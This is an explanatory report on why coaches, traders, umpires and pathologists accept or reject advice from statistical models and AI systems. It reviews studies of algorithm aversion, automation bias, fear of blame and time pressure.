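Some possible errors would make models recommend too many tries. Coaches are more likely to go for it when they have good reason to expect success, so the average result of past tries may overstate the chances of a team that would normally kick. But past results can also understate a team's chances. Brill and Wyner (2024), in *Fourth Down Conversion Frequencies Are Higher Than You Think*, found that teams going for it on fourth and five were on average the weaker side, perhaps because weaker teams are more often behind late in a game. Correcting for team strength raised the estimated chance of success for evenly matched teams from 42.7%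 to 43.7%.

*Beyond the Binder* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, found that college coaches were too aggressive in important fourth-down situations, the opposite of the usual conclusion, and that this lost them about a quarter of a game a year. It compared coaches' decisions with the recommendations of win-probability models built from four seasons of college games, starting in 2021. The thesis calls for more validation, and a single student project can't outweigh the evidence from professional football. The two results may also be compatible, since college coaches may behave differently and the data begin after aggressive decisions had become fashionable. Advice to "be more aggressive" can be right for some groups of coaches and wrong for others.

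Opponents also adapt. If defences expect more tries and practise against them, *p* will fall. If opponents also go for it more often, they will get more out of every possession, so both a punt and a failed try will be worse for the team than estimates from old games. The threshold could then move either way, depending on whether punts or failed tries get worse faster.

Even after allowing for uncertainty, Brill and colleagues found that coaches were too cautious, which is a good argument for the usual advice. On plays with a confident recommendation, coaches made the right choice 91% of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49% of the time when they should have gone for it. Random error in the model would not produce such a lopsided pattern, though a consistent bias, such as the rounded distances that Lopez corrected, could produce some of it. Brill and colleagues also report that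 the success rate has not fallen as teams have gone for it more often, but this is weaker evidence because the overall rate also depends on how many yards teams needed.

People might also kick too often because they underestimate *p*. Brill and Wyner report that nine members of Brill's fantasy football league guessed the chance of gaining five yards on fourth down. Their average guess was 36%, but teams succeeded on 42.7% of such tries from 2006 to 2021. The researchers' own guess, and those of a colleague and an employee of an NFL team, were also too low. If the threshold is 40%, someone relying on the average guess would kick even though the record favors going for it. This was an informal poll and no head coach took part, but any coach who thinks a model's advice is reckless could check their own estimate against the record in the same way.

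### What a coach's choices can reveal about risk

Most studies assume that coaches want to win and ask how far their decisions fall short. In *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead assumed that the coaches' decisions were the best ones for some goal, and looked for the goal that would explain them.

They described each goal with a quantile, which marks a position in the range of possible results. The 30th percentile, for example, is the result that an option matches or falls below 30% of the time. A coach who compares options by their 30th percentiles is mostly looking at how badly each could turn out, while one who uses the 70th is looking at how well. On fourth and four at the opponent's 38-yard line, a punt ranks best at a low quantile, a field goal at a higher one, and going for it at one higher still. The researchers searched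 NFL decisions from 2014 to 2022 for the quantile that explained the most choices.

The coaches generally behaved as if they were using low quantiles. They took more risk in the opponent's half of the field than in their own, and more in later seasons than in earlier ones. They were nearly always more cautious than Baldwin's 4th Down Bot, whose recommendations the researchers analysed in the same way. The main exception was that coaches were about as bold as the bot when their team was in the opponent's half of the field and had less than a 5% chance of winning.

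These results can't show whether a coach's caution is a preference or a mistake, because the method assumes that coaches make no mistakes. Fear of blame may well play a part. In *Risk it or kick it?*, published by his university, BYU, Sandholtz says that "Coaches think about factors beyond just the win or loss of a game", including their reputation. But suppose again that the threshold is 40%, and that the true chance of success is 43%. One coach wants only to win, but he kicks because he believes the chance is 36%. Another knows it is 43%, but kicks because he dislikes the risk. From their choices alone, both look equally cautious. The first needs better figures, while the second needs to talk to the team's owner about what the team wants from him. To tell them apart, someone has to ask each coach for his estimate of *p* before the decision.

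Differences between teams can cause the same confusion. Sandholtz and colleagues used league-wide chances of success because they had too few plays to estimate each team's. BYU reports that Nick Sirianni of the Philadelphia Eagles ranked sixth of 85 coaches in willingness to take risks. But the Eagles had the "tush push", in which teammates shove the quarterback forward from behind, and Brill and colleagues note that it succeeded far more often than the average play with a yard to gain. Some of Sirianni's apparent willingness to take risks may therefore reflect his team's higher chance of success, *p*.

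The bot's own results are the clearest reason for caution. The bot is designed to maximise win probability everywhere on the field, but the method assigned it a greater tolerance for risk in the opponent's half than in its own. This surprised Sandholtz and colleagues, who suggested that biases in the data and the structure of the bot's model might explain it. Some of the difference the method finds in coaches' risk tolerance between the two halves may have the same source. The comparison between coaches and the bot is more trustworthy, since any such distortion should affect both.

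### Why Denver's failed try settles nothing

Sean Payton turned down a field goal against New England to go for it on fourth down, a choice on which the public models had disagreed. The try failed and his team lost by three points, the value of the field goal, but the result does not by itself show that he was wrong.

The failure is weak evidence, even about *p*. Suppose one analyst had put the chance of success at 60% and another at 50% (these figures are invented). Failure had a 40% chance if the first analyst was right and a 50% chance if the second was. Someone who had found them equally believable before the play should afterwards favour the second by only 56% to 44%. The failure provides no evidence about W_kick, because Denver didn't kick.

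The final score is also weak evidence. Three more points for Denver would have made it 10–10 only if the rest of the game had gone the same way. After a field goal, New England would have received a kickoff instead of taking over near its own goal line, and both coaches would have made later decisions with a different score. The snow matters more, because three points are worth more than usual when neither side can move the ball. If the forecast made such a game likely, a model that left it out undervalued the kick. The snow is no reason to criticise either Payton or the model if nobody could have foreseen it.

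Payton's regret about changing the play from a run to a pass is a separate matter, because it concerns how he tried to gain the yard. Public models can't be used to evaluate that choice, because they have no data on which play the coach has in mind.

Results can also make a model look better than it is. In December 2022 the Las Vegas Raiders punted against the Los Angeles Rams, although Brill and colleagues' model favoured going for it by 2.9 points. The Rams then drove 98 yards and won. This does not show that the model was right, because a punt that leaves the opponent 98 yards from the goal line has gone about as well as a punt can.

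### Checks to make before trusting an adviser

A model is *calibrated* if the teams it gives a 70% chance go on to win about 70% of the time. Calibration is the natural first check on any adviser that gives probabilities, but checking it takes a lot of data. Over 100 separate games, a perfectly calibrated 70% forecast could easily produce anywhere from 61 to 79 wins. Hundreds of plays from a few games don't help much, because each game has only one result.

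A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. For example, a forecast of 50% for every team in every game would be perfectly calibrated, since one team wins and the other loses. A model should therefore also beat simple alternatives on games that weren't used to train it. Brill and colleagues scored several models with log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, so lower scores are better. A coin flip scored 0.693, the betting market's pre-game forecast 0.609, Baldwin's model 0.476, and their own model 0.440.

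The games in such a test must be new to the model. Ruscio and Guiliano's model had an almost perfect calibration curve, but they split their data by play, not by game. The training data could therefore include other fourth downs from the same game, along with the result, which can make a model look better than it is. They were also able to check only the forecasts for the choices coaches made, but a threshold depends just as much on the forecast for the option the coach rejected.

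Which model does better can depend on how the forecasts are scored. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) compared ESPN's win-probability model with an open-source one that Baldwin helped to build, using four NFL games as an illustration. On average, ESPN's model did better on two standard scores, including log loss, and the open-source model did better on a third, based on betting theory. Four games are too few to show which model is better, and anyone running a longer test should choose the score before seeing the results.

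An adviser should also come with a margin of error for its recommendation, showing how often the advice would change if the data had been slightly different. If the supplier can't provide one, an analyst can vary each win probability by one or two percentage points, as in the invented case above, and see whether the threshold crosses the estimated chance of success.

The next step is to check whether the advice leaves out relevant inputs. Ruscio and Guiliano tested Romer's chart and the New York Times bot, both of which use only field position and yards to go. Using their own model, they estimated that following either one on plays where it disagreed with the coach would have lowered the chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points on average. A coach who ignored such a chart because his team was nine points behind with four minutes left was not showing algorithm aversion, since the chart did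 not account for score or time.

For each thing that the expert can see and the model can't, it is worth asking which of the four numbers it changes, and whether it changes that number enough to cross the threshold. It is also worth checking that the model really does leave it out. Many models already include the betting market's view of the two teams, and a coach who lowers *p* because the opponent is strong may be counting the same fact twice. (How much freedom to give an expert with private information is a question of its own.)

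Finally, the situation may be unlike anything in the data. Brill and colleagues' first field goal model gave a real chance of success to a 73-yard kick, which nobody had ever made, so they added 500 invented misses from extreme distances. Sandholtz and colleagues had a similar problem in parts of the field where coaches almost never go for it. Their raw estimates recommended going for it in odd, isolated spots until they smoothed the figures and used results from third downs. Both fixes are sensible, but the advice in those situations is based more on the researchers' assumptions than on football games.

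Past data can also become outdated when the rules change. Brill and colleagues assumed that a team receiving a kickoff starts 75 yards from the goal line, as it usually did in their data, and they note that the league's new kickoff rule will alter that. The change affects the value of every field goal, since a kickoff follows each one. An analyst can look for such problems by counting how many past cases resemble the present one in the ways that matter. A trader can do the same with a buy signal on a day of violent price swings. If the signal's history contains only three such days, its good record on the other thousand is little help in deciding what to do now.

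## How to find out why an expert rejects or accepts advice

Two coaches may each reject half of the good advice they get from a model. One stopped trusting the model after a try it recommended failed and lost him a game in September. The other trusts it but expects the newspapers to blame him if he follows it and loses. A summary of the model's record might restore the first coach's trust, but it wouldn't address the second coach's worry about blame. Their rates of under-reliance are the same, so choosing a remedy also requires evidence of why each coach rejects the advice.

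Asking experts why they reject advice is a start, but they don't always know, and few will tell an employer that they are protecting their job. A more reliable method is to change one condition, such as who can see the decision, and watch whether the expert's behaviour changes. Most of the experiments below work this way, and a trainer can copy several of them. The trainer needs to check the advice itself first, because a trader who ignores a bad signal doesn't necessarily have a psychological reason for rejecting advice.

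### When a machine makes a visible mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 people and a statistical model used business-school students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay. Before choosing, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither.

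People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was the better forecaster. Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in this task and 90–97% larger in a later one about air travel. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and the 610 who saw the model do better were still among the least likely to choose it.

Seeing the model's mistakes reduced people's confidence in it more than seeing their own mistakes reduced their confidence in themselves. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in themselves averaged 2.70 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason is that people believe humans learn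 from mistakes and machines don't, so they expect a machine to repeat its errors.

An expert's records suggest this reaction if the expert uses the advice less after it fails conspicuously, but not after their own failures. A coach has less excuse for reacting this way than the participants did, because the participants saw real forecasting errors, whereas a fourth-down try can fail even when the recommendation was right.

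Showing the 741 people the expert's record next to the machine's did not restore their trust, though they saw this comparison for only 10 or 15 forecasts.

### The right to make small changes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that letting people adjust a model's forecasts worked better. They asked 288 people to forecast how 20 school pupils had ranked on a mathematics test, on a scale of 100, and told them that the model missed by 17.5 places on average. 76% of people chose to use the model when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten places, compared with 32% when they had to use its forecasts unchanged.

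A later experiment with 816 people varied how much they could change the model's forecasts. When they could move a forecast by up to ten places, 71% chose to use the model, compared with 68% when the limit was two places and 47% when they could change nothing. People with the two-place limit moved forecasts by only 1.33 places on average. Each group that could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors than the group that couldn't, mainly because more of its members used the model.

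Being able to adjust the result by two places had almost as much effect as being able to adjust it by ten, so these people seem to have wanted a say in the result more than the power to correct a particular mistake. Economists use the term *control premium* for what people give up to make a decision themselves. Bouacida and colleagues link it to their chess players' refusal of advice, since the players often kept their own answers over those of a known master.

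The limit should apply to the size of the changes. Dietvorst and colleagues also let some people overrule the model completely on ten of 20 forecasts. This option was just as popular, but in an experiment with 1,040 people, those offered it forecast no better than those who could only use the model unchanged or not at all.

A trader can use this remedy directly by changing the size of a recommended purchase by up to, say, 10%. A coach who is advised to go for it can only accept or reject the advice. The nearest equivalent for him is to adjust the estimated chance of success by a few percentage points before the model compares the options. He could then reverse close recommendations but not lopsided ones. These experiments did not test that version. An expert who wants control will typically make many small changes that don't improve the results overall.

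### Why other experiments find that people prefer algorithms

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict all this. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the same advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and could then revise their guesses. People who read that the advice came from an algorithm moved an average of 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice, while those who read that it came from other people moved 30%. Logg and colleagues call this preference *algorithm appreciation*. When they asked other researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment on romantic attraction, those researchers expected the opposite.

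The main difference is that these participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, too, people with no experience of the model either preferred it or were about evenly split. Trust starts fairly high and falls when people see errors. So a chess player, who almost never catches Stockfish in an error, should be easier to convince than a coach, who sees recommended tries fail every week.

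People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. Logg and colleagues offered 403 people a choice of whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms therefore comes from people's high opinion of their own judgment.

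People can also prefer an algorithm to a person and still use it too little. In another experiment with 671 people, participants gave a weight of 0.24 to the guess of one randomly chosen person and 0.34 to an algorithm that drew on the guesses of 314 people. Logg and colleagues calculate that the best weights would have been about 0.5 and 1, so participants underweighted the algorithm by more than they underweighted the person.

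*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent attempt by Qin and colleagues to reconcile the two sets of findings. Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer the algorithm only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for it to fit the individual case. A coach who says that the model "doesn't know my team" is objecting that it doesn't fit his case, even if he accepts that it is better on average. The useful response is to check whether the model includes team strength, and to add it if not.

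### Experts who reject everyone's advice

Logg and colleagues also tested 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, and 301 people recruited online. Everyone guessed the man's weight and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online group relied more on advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals relied little on any advice.

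The professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the online group's when the advice carried the algorithm label. That result rests on only three events, and one of them, sanctions over a cyber attack, happened after the advice had put its chance at 12%. The evidence that the professionals discounted advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that discounting it made their forecasts worse.

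An expert who ignores a machine's advice might have ignored the same advice from a person, and a trainer can test this by changing the advice's label. Logg and colleagues could do so without lying because their advice was an average of other people's answers, which they could truthfully attribute either to people or to an algorithm. A trainer could use the average estimate of several other coaches in the same way. If the expert responds the same way to both labels, there is little point in trying to improve the machine's reputation.

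Another test is to show the coach the model's figures and ask him to judge a colleague's decisions. A coach who sides with the model against his colleagues, but not against himself, is attached to his own judgment. In the study that found 88% and 66%, participants chose before making any estimate, so they were attached to themselves as judges rather than to a particular answer. Stating an answer aloud may increase resistance.

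Some resistance to advice is reasonable. In an experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), people made visual judgments and then received advice from another person or an algorithm. They reversed only 29.5% of the choices that conflicted with the advice, but did so more often when their first choice had been wrong, so they had some idea of when they needed help. According to the review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people discount advice in general partly because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

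Experience alone may not correct overconfidence. *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, cites a 2025 study by Heck and colleagues, which found that tournament chess players remained overconfident despite years of accurate, public feedback from their ratings and results.

### Blame

Coaches usually kick on fourth down, so a coach who kicks and loses has followed custom. If he goes for it on a model's recommendation and loses, critics can attack him both for breaking with custom and for letting a machine decide.

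Several experiments support parts of this explanation. The 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues cites work by Shaffer and colleagues showing that people judge professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person. Almog found in 2025 that people can disregard AI recommendations out of concern for their image, even when no money depends on what others think. In another of his experiments, people used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. None of these experiments measured how much blame a coach or trader would face.

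The best practical test is to compare decisions that others can see with similar ones they can't. If a coach follows the model's advice in private exercises but departs from it in televised games, fear of blame is a likely cause, although the pressure of a real game could also contribute. Before the season, his employer could state in writing that it wants him to follow the model in certain situations and won't blame him if an attempt fails.

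### What public correction did to tennis umpires

The most detailed evidence from real contests concerns correction after a decision rather than advice before it. Tennis officials judged by eye whether a ball had landed in or out. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge these calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs the ball's path, showed the result on a large screen, so the whole stadium saw when an official was overruled.

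*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) compared 109 men's matches from before the change with 589 from after it. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the balls landed in both periods, so the researchers could also score unchallenged calls. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share that officials wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points.

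Officials seem to have shifted towards wrongly calling balls "in", plausibly because that mistake causes less trouble under the rules. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the challenger wins the point. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

The officials also reacted to corrections during a match. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, they became more likely to call later close balls "in". The shift was 11.5 percentage points larger than after a challenge that upheld an "out" call.

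Review did not clearly make officials more accurate or less careful. Within 100 mm of the line, their error rate fell by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. On serves within 20 mm, it rose by 7.3 points. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) used an earlier version of the study to report that umpires had become more accurate overall, but the revised figures are too uncertain to support that.

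The main finding is also limited because tournaments did not adopt review at random. When the researchers looked only at tournaments they had observed with and without review, the shift between the two kinds of error was smaller and could have been due to chance. They also can't tell whether the shift came from embarrassment, learning or a wish to avoid arguments, though a leading official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

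Coaches now face similar scrutiny, because anyone can check a fourth-down decision against a public model's recommendation. If critics pay more attention to timid kicks than to reckless tries, coaches may make more reckless tries, and their overall agreement with the model might barely change. An analyst should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

### Following advice for protection

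Fear of blame can also make experts accept advice. According to Almog and colleagues, a 2026 study by Albright found that recommendations to release defendants on lenient bail terms changed judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same. A judge who has a recommendation on file can point to it if the defendant commits a crime. Liam Coen's defence of his field goal, that "everything said" to kick, would protect a coach from blame in the same way.

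Whether visibility increases or reduces deference probably depends on whether the audience respects the AI. Following its advice is safer for an expert whose employer has endorsed it, but if the public regards it as a gimmick, the expert is safer ignoring it. It is a sign of protective deference when an expert follows recommendations more often if a superior can see them, and afterwards can give no reason except the recommendation. Asking for a one-sentence reason before the result is known makes this easier to detect.

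### A long run of correct advice

Automation bias can be a habit that people learn from good advice. Suppose that checking a signal costs a trader $30 worth of time and catches half of all faulty signals, and that each faulty signal would lose $5,000. Checking then pays if more than 1.2% of signals are faulty, since 1.2% × ½ × $5,000 = $30. (These figures are invented.)

After 100 good signals in a row, the trader may reasonably estimate the fault rate at about 1% and stop checking. But if the true rate were 2%, a run of 100 good signals would still occur about 13% of the time, and each check would be worth $50. The trader is also unlikely to discover the mistake soon, because without checks, faults go unnoticed and the run seems to continue. The fault rate may also rise, for instance when the market changes.

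Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis*, describe the same danger, that users relax their checks after a few accurate results and can then miss a serious error. They tested how trust changes over time in a simulation, so their results can't show how quickly real experts relax.

A trainer could measure the strength of this habit with the design in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which used 30 chess puzzles. At puzzle 20, the researchers made the AI's advice better for some groups and worse for others. When the advice gets worse, the more puzzles a player completes before starting to reject more of it, the stronger the habit.

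If ordinary records show checks getting shorter during a good run and longer again after someone catches an error, this suggests that the trader's trust depends on recent results. A firm can require full checks of a few randomly chosen recommendations, including some that look safe. This maintains some checking and lets the firm estimate the fault rate without relying on which recommendations the trader feels like checking.

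### Low confidence

A person's confidence in their own answer can matter more than their opinion of the machine. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites Chong and colleagues for this conclusion, and one of the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues shows how this can happen. They paid some of 206 people for every forecast within 20 places of the truth and used stricter rules for the others. The looser target didn't make the forecasts easier, but it raised people's confidence in themselves to 3.20, against 2.67 under the stricter rules, and they tended to choose the model less often. Their confidence in the model was about the same.

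An expert who has just lost three games may accept more advice because he doubts himself more, even though the adviser is no better than before. This helps if the answers he doubts are more likely to be wrong. A trainer can check by recording how sure he is of each first answer, before he sees the advice, and whether it is right. If the answers he doubts are right as often as the others, his doubt is a poor reason to defer, and showing him the figures may help him see that.

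### Advice that arrives first, and advisers that write

An expert who sees the advice before thinking has no answer of his own to compare it with. He may start from the AI's figure and adjust it too little, an effect called *anchoring*. Collins points out in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that starting from a sensible figure is often a good strategy. It becomes a problem when the expert knows something relevant, such as an injury to the quarterback, and still barely adjusts the figure.

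Wunderlich and colleagues used a method that can measure this pull. Before the 2024 Olympics, 273 people, many of them active in the sports they judged, estimated teams' chances of winning. For many matches, they first saw a figure labelled as coming from an AI or from an expert. The researchers had set this figure a little too high or too low, with the two versions about 15 points apart. If the resulting estimates differed by six points, the figure would have a weight of 6 ÷ 15, or 0.4.

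Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's reduces anchoring on the advice, but it can make them give their first answer too much weight. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had already decided whether two faces matched were confident when they rejected wrong advice, but when they correctly switched to the AI's answer, they were no more confident than when they made mistakes.

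Language models make early advice much more common, because users can ask for a finished answer before trying the problem. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people solving puzzles could consult a chatbot secretly set to answer some of them wrong. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on more than half of the puzzles, and they followed over 90% of the correct advice and about 80% of the wrong advice.

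The 80% is not a rate of over-reliance as defined here, since some of those people would have been wrong without the chatbot, and they may have opened the chat because they were stuck. Accuracy is a better guide. It was about 46% without help, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about a third.

Older findings about labelling an adviser as AI or human may matter less with advisers like ChatGPT. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered questions and then saw advice from a GPT model. Calling the adviser an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert" made no significant difference to how much weight they gave the advice. More worryingly, whether the advice was correct didn't matter either.

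Expertise may also protect people from relying too much on AI less than the study of security professionals suggests. INSEAD Knowledge's *How demand AI assistance undermines learning* reports that both beginners and advanced players relied too much on AI help they could request during training, and continued even though they knew it. The security professionals received unrequested advice after committing to an answer, whereas these players could ask for help whenever a problem became hard. This difference may explain why the professionals used too little advice and the players too much.

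These recent experiments involved puzzles, quizzes and training, so they provide little evidence about a coach with a printed chart, who is more like the people in the 2015 and 2018 studies. A trader who asks a chatbot about a purchase before looking at the figures is more like the puzzle solvers.

### From pattern to remedy

An expert may reject or accept advice for more than one reason, so trying a remedy also tests the diagnosis. If the remedy changes nothing after a fair trial, the diagnosis was probably wrong.

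| Pattern in the records | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Use of advice drops after the machine's visible failures, but not after the expert's own | Harsher judgment of machine errors | Let the expert adjust the advice within a small limit |
| The expert makes many small changes that don't improve results | Wish for control | Keep the right to adjust, but limit the size of each change |
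| The expert rejects people's advice as often as the machine's, and sides with the model only about colleagues' decisions | Attachment to own judgment | Have the expert review old decisions, including his own, without names |
| The expert follows advice in private but not in public, or his errors lean towards the kind that attracts less criticism | Fear of blame | State the policy in advance and judge decisions by what was known at the time |
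| The expert follows advice more when superiors can see it, and gives no other reason | Shared responsibility | Ask for a reason before the result is known |
| Checks become shorter during a run of good advice | Learned automation bias | Require full checks of a random sample |
| Acceptance rises with the expert's doubt, even where his first answers are usually right | Low confidence | Show how often first answers are right at each level of confidence |
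| The expert accepts more wrong advice when it comes before his own answer | Anchoring on early advice | Ask for a first answer before showing the advice |

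## How to plan for a shortage of time

Every way of checking AI advice takes time, including asking an expert for their own answer before showing them the advice. A coach with 40 seconds between plays can't do every check, and he will usually make a better choice about which to skip the day before the game than during it.

### What a deadline does to a decision

In a hypothetical case, an analyst tells a coach that a model puts a fourth-down try's chance of success at 70%, and that going for it is right if the chance is above 60%. With plenty of time, the coach would compare several plays, check whether the model accounts for his injured blocker and the wind, lower the estimate to 55%, and decide to kick.

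With ten seconds left, he considers fewer alternatives, perhaps only the recommended play and a kick. He also checks fewer factors, so he remembers the blocker but not the wind. He lowers the estimate to 65%, runs out of time and goes for it. If he had started from his own estimate of 45%, he would have stayed near it because of the same rush, and he might have rejected good advice.

Research supports each of these steps. Lack of time stops chess players from calculating long sequences of moves, according to work by Sigman and colleagues cited in *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess* (Carow and Witzig, 2024). *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that hurried people use less of the available information. Anchoring also tends to get stronger under time pressure, because people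 stop adjusting away from the anchor sooner.

The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation. Having less time before their first answer did not consistently make people follow the AI more, but having less time after the recommendation usually made them follow it less, perhaps because they already had an answer and no time to reconsider it.

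### Seeing the advice first or answering first

Swaroop and colleagues tested the order directly with logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It gave a short reason that people could check. The AI alone would have scored 70%, with half a point for each inferior medicine.

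In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw the AI's recommendation along with each puzzle, some saw it after giving their own answer, some had no AI, and another group got a random mixture. Half of the conditions included an on-screen timer showing the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, though people could continue after it ran out.

| Condition | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timer | Average score, without and with timer | Wrong or inferior advice followed, without and with timer |
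|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 and 44 | 66% and 51% | Not applicable |
| Advice first | 76 and 41 | 77% and 74% | 41% and 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 and 55 | 79% and 76% | 36% and 44% |

The timer clearly increased the share of bad advice that people followed when they saw the advice before answering. The smaller increase among people who answered before seeing it could be due to chance. These rates include mistakes people would have made without the advice, and hurried people make more of those, so part of the increase may be people's own mistakes that happened to match the advice.

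People who saw the advice first scored almost as well with the timer as without it, while the scores of people without AI fell by 15 points. Relying more on an adviser that is right most of the time can be a sensible response to a deadline. At the speeds in the table, someone who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn 22 points, while someone who answered first would finish about 22 puzzles and earn 17 points.

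A trader with a long queue of similar orders may do better by looking at the AI's advice first, because time saved on one order can go to the next. A football coach gains nothing by finishing a fourth-down decision early. Forming his own answer before he sees the advice is worth the extra seconds if bad advice is common or harmful enough, and if he can form a useful opinion in that time.

Whether people should see the advice first or answer first may also depend on the person. People who followed more bad advice in the first half of the session tended to follow more in the second half too. On hard puzzles with a timer, this group scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. The analysis was exploratory, but a trainer could run the same comparison and ask only the experts who benefit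 to answer before seeing the advice.

An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Over-reliance did not clearly increase with the timer, possibly because people who had worked with it kept hurrying after it was removed. A trainer who drills experts under time limits should check that they still slow down when they have time.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

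*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) report evidence from trained experts. Both papers describe 28 pathology professionals, 20 images and a two-week gap between rounds, so they almost certainly analyse the same data and should count as one experiment.

The participants, most of whom had over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. They first worked alone, then two weeks later judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The average weight they gave the AI's estimate was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

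That increase is small, and the measure may exaggerate it. Rosbach and colleagues calculated

|final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − advice|),

which ignores the direction of the change. An expert who first says 40%, sees advice of 60% and ends at 30% has moved away from the advice. The usual formula gives −0.5, but this one gives 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.25. Any ordinary variation between two estimates made two weeks apart therefore looks like use of advice, and hurried estimates probably vary more.

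Wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct first judgment equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) each. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition, this difference could be due to chance.

The AI also offset much of the harm from time pressure. Working alone, the experts missed by 13.6 points on average without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they missed by 11.7 and 12.2. Hurried experts with the AI were more accurate than unhurried experts without it, but everyone did the AI round second and may have improved with practice.

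### Help that arrives too late

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied when people could use a language model. They asked 393 people to act as city council members and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water-pollution dispute. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write the essay. Some could question a chatbot about the documents only in the first third of the session, some throughout, some only in the final third, and some not at all. The researchers gave the essays points for valid arguments and good use of sources, and subtracted points for errors.

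| Access to the chatbot | Average essay score with 10 minutes | Average essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, both groups that had the chatbot from the start clearly outperformed the group that got it late. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but the differences between individual groups could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the best time to give access depends on the deadline than that early access hurts performance when people have 30 minutes.

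When an expert has little time, the evidence favours giving them a short machine summary at the start. A recommendation that arrives near the deadline can use up the seconds the expert needs to act. Among people who had ten minutes and got the chatbot late, 38% said they couldn't use it effectively. With more time, the expert can work alone first and then ask the machine what is missing. Among people who had 30 minutes, those with late access wrote less one-sided essays than those with no access, and made about as many arguments.

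When people had 30 minutes, early help also reduced how much they remembered. Those with continuous access later recalled the main points of about two of the seven documents, compared with three for those who worked alone. A coach who has only read a summary may struggle when the opponent does something the summary didn't cover. But the task had no opponent, and it was more like preparing a game plan than choosing a play.

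### Why high stakes are a separate problem

People usually speed up under a time limit and slow down when the stakes are higher. The two are easy to lump together as "pressure" when they occur at the same time, as in the last minute of a final.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) first reported that performance pressure improved the use of advice. They asked online workers to identify fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was wrong about half of them. Some workers received fixed pay, while others lost part of a bonus for each mistake. When a mistake cost 80 cents of a $2 bonus, workers accepted more useful advice than those on fixed pay and resisted harmful advice about as well. But accuracy hardly differed, at 48% with fixed pay and 49% across the performance-pay group.

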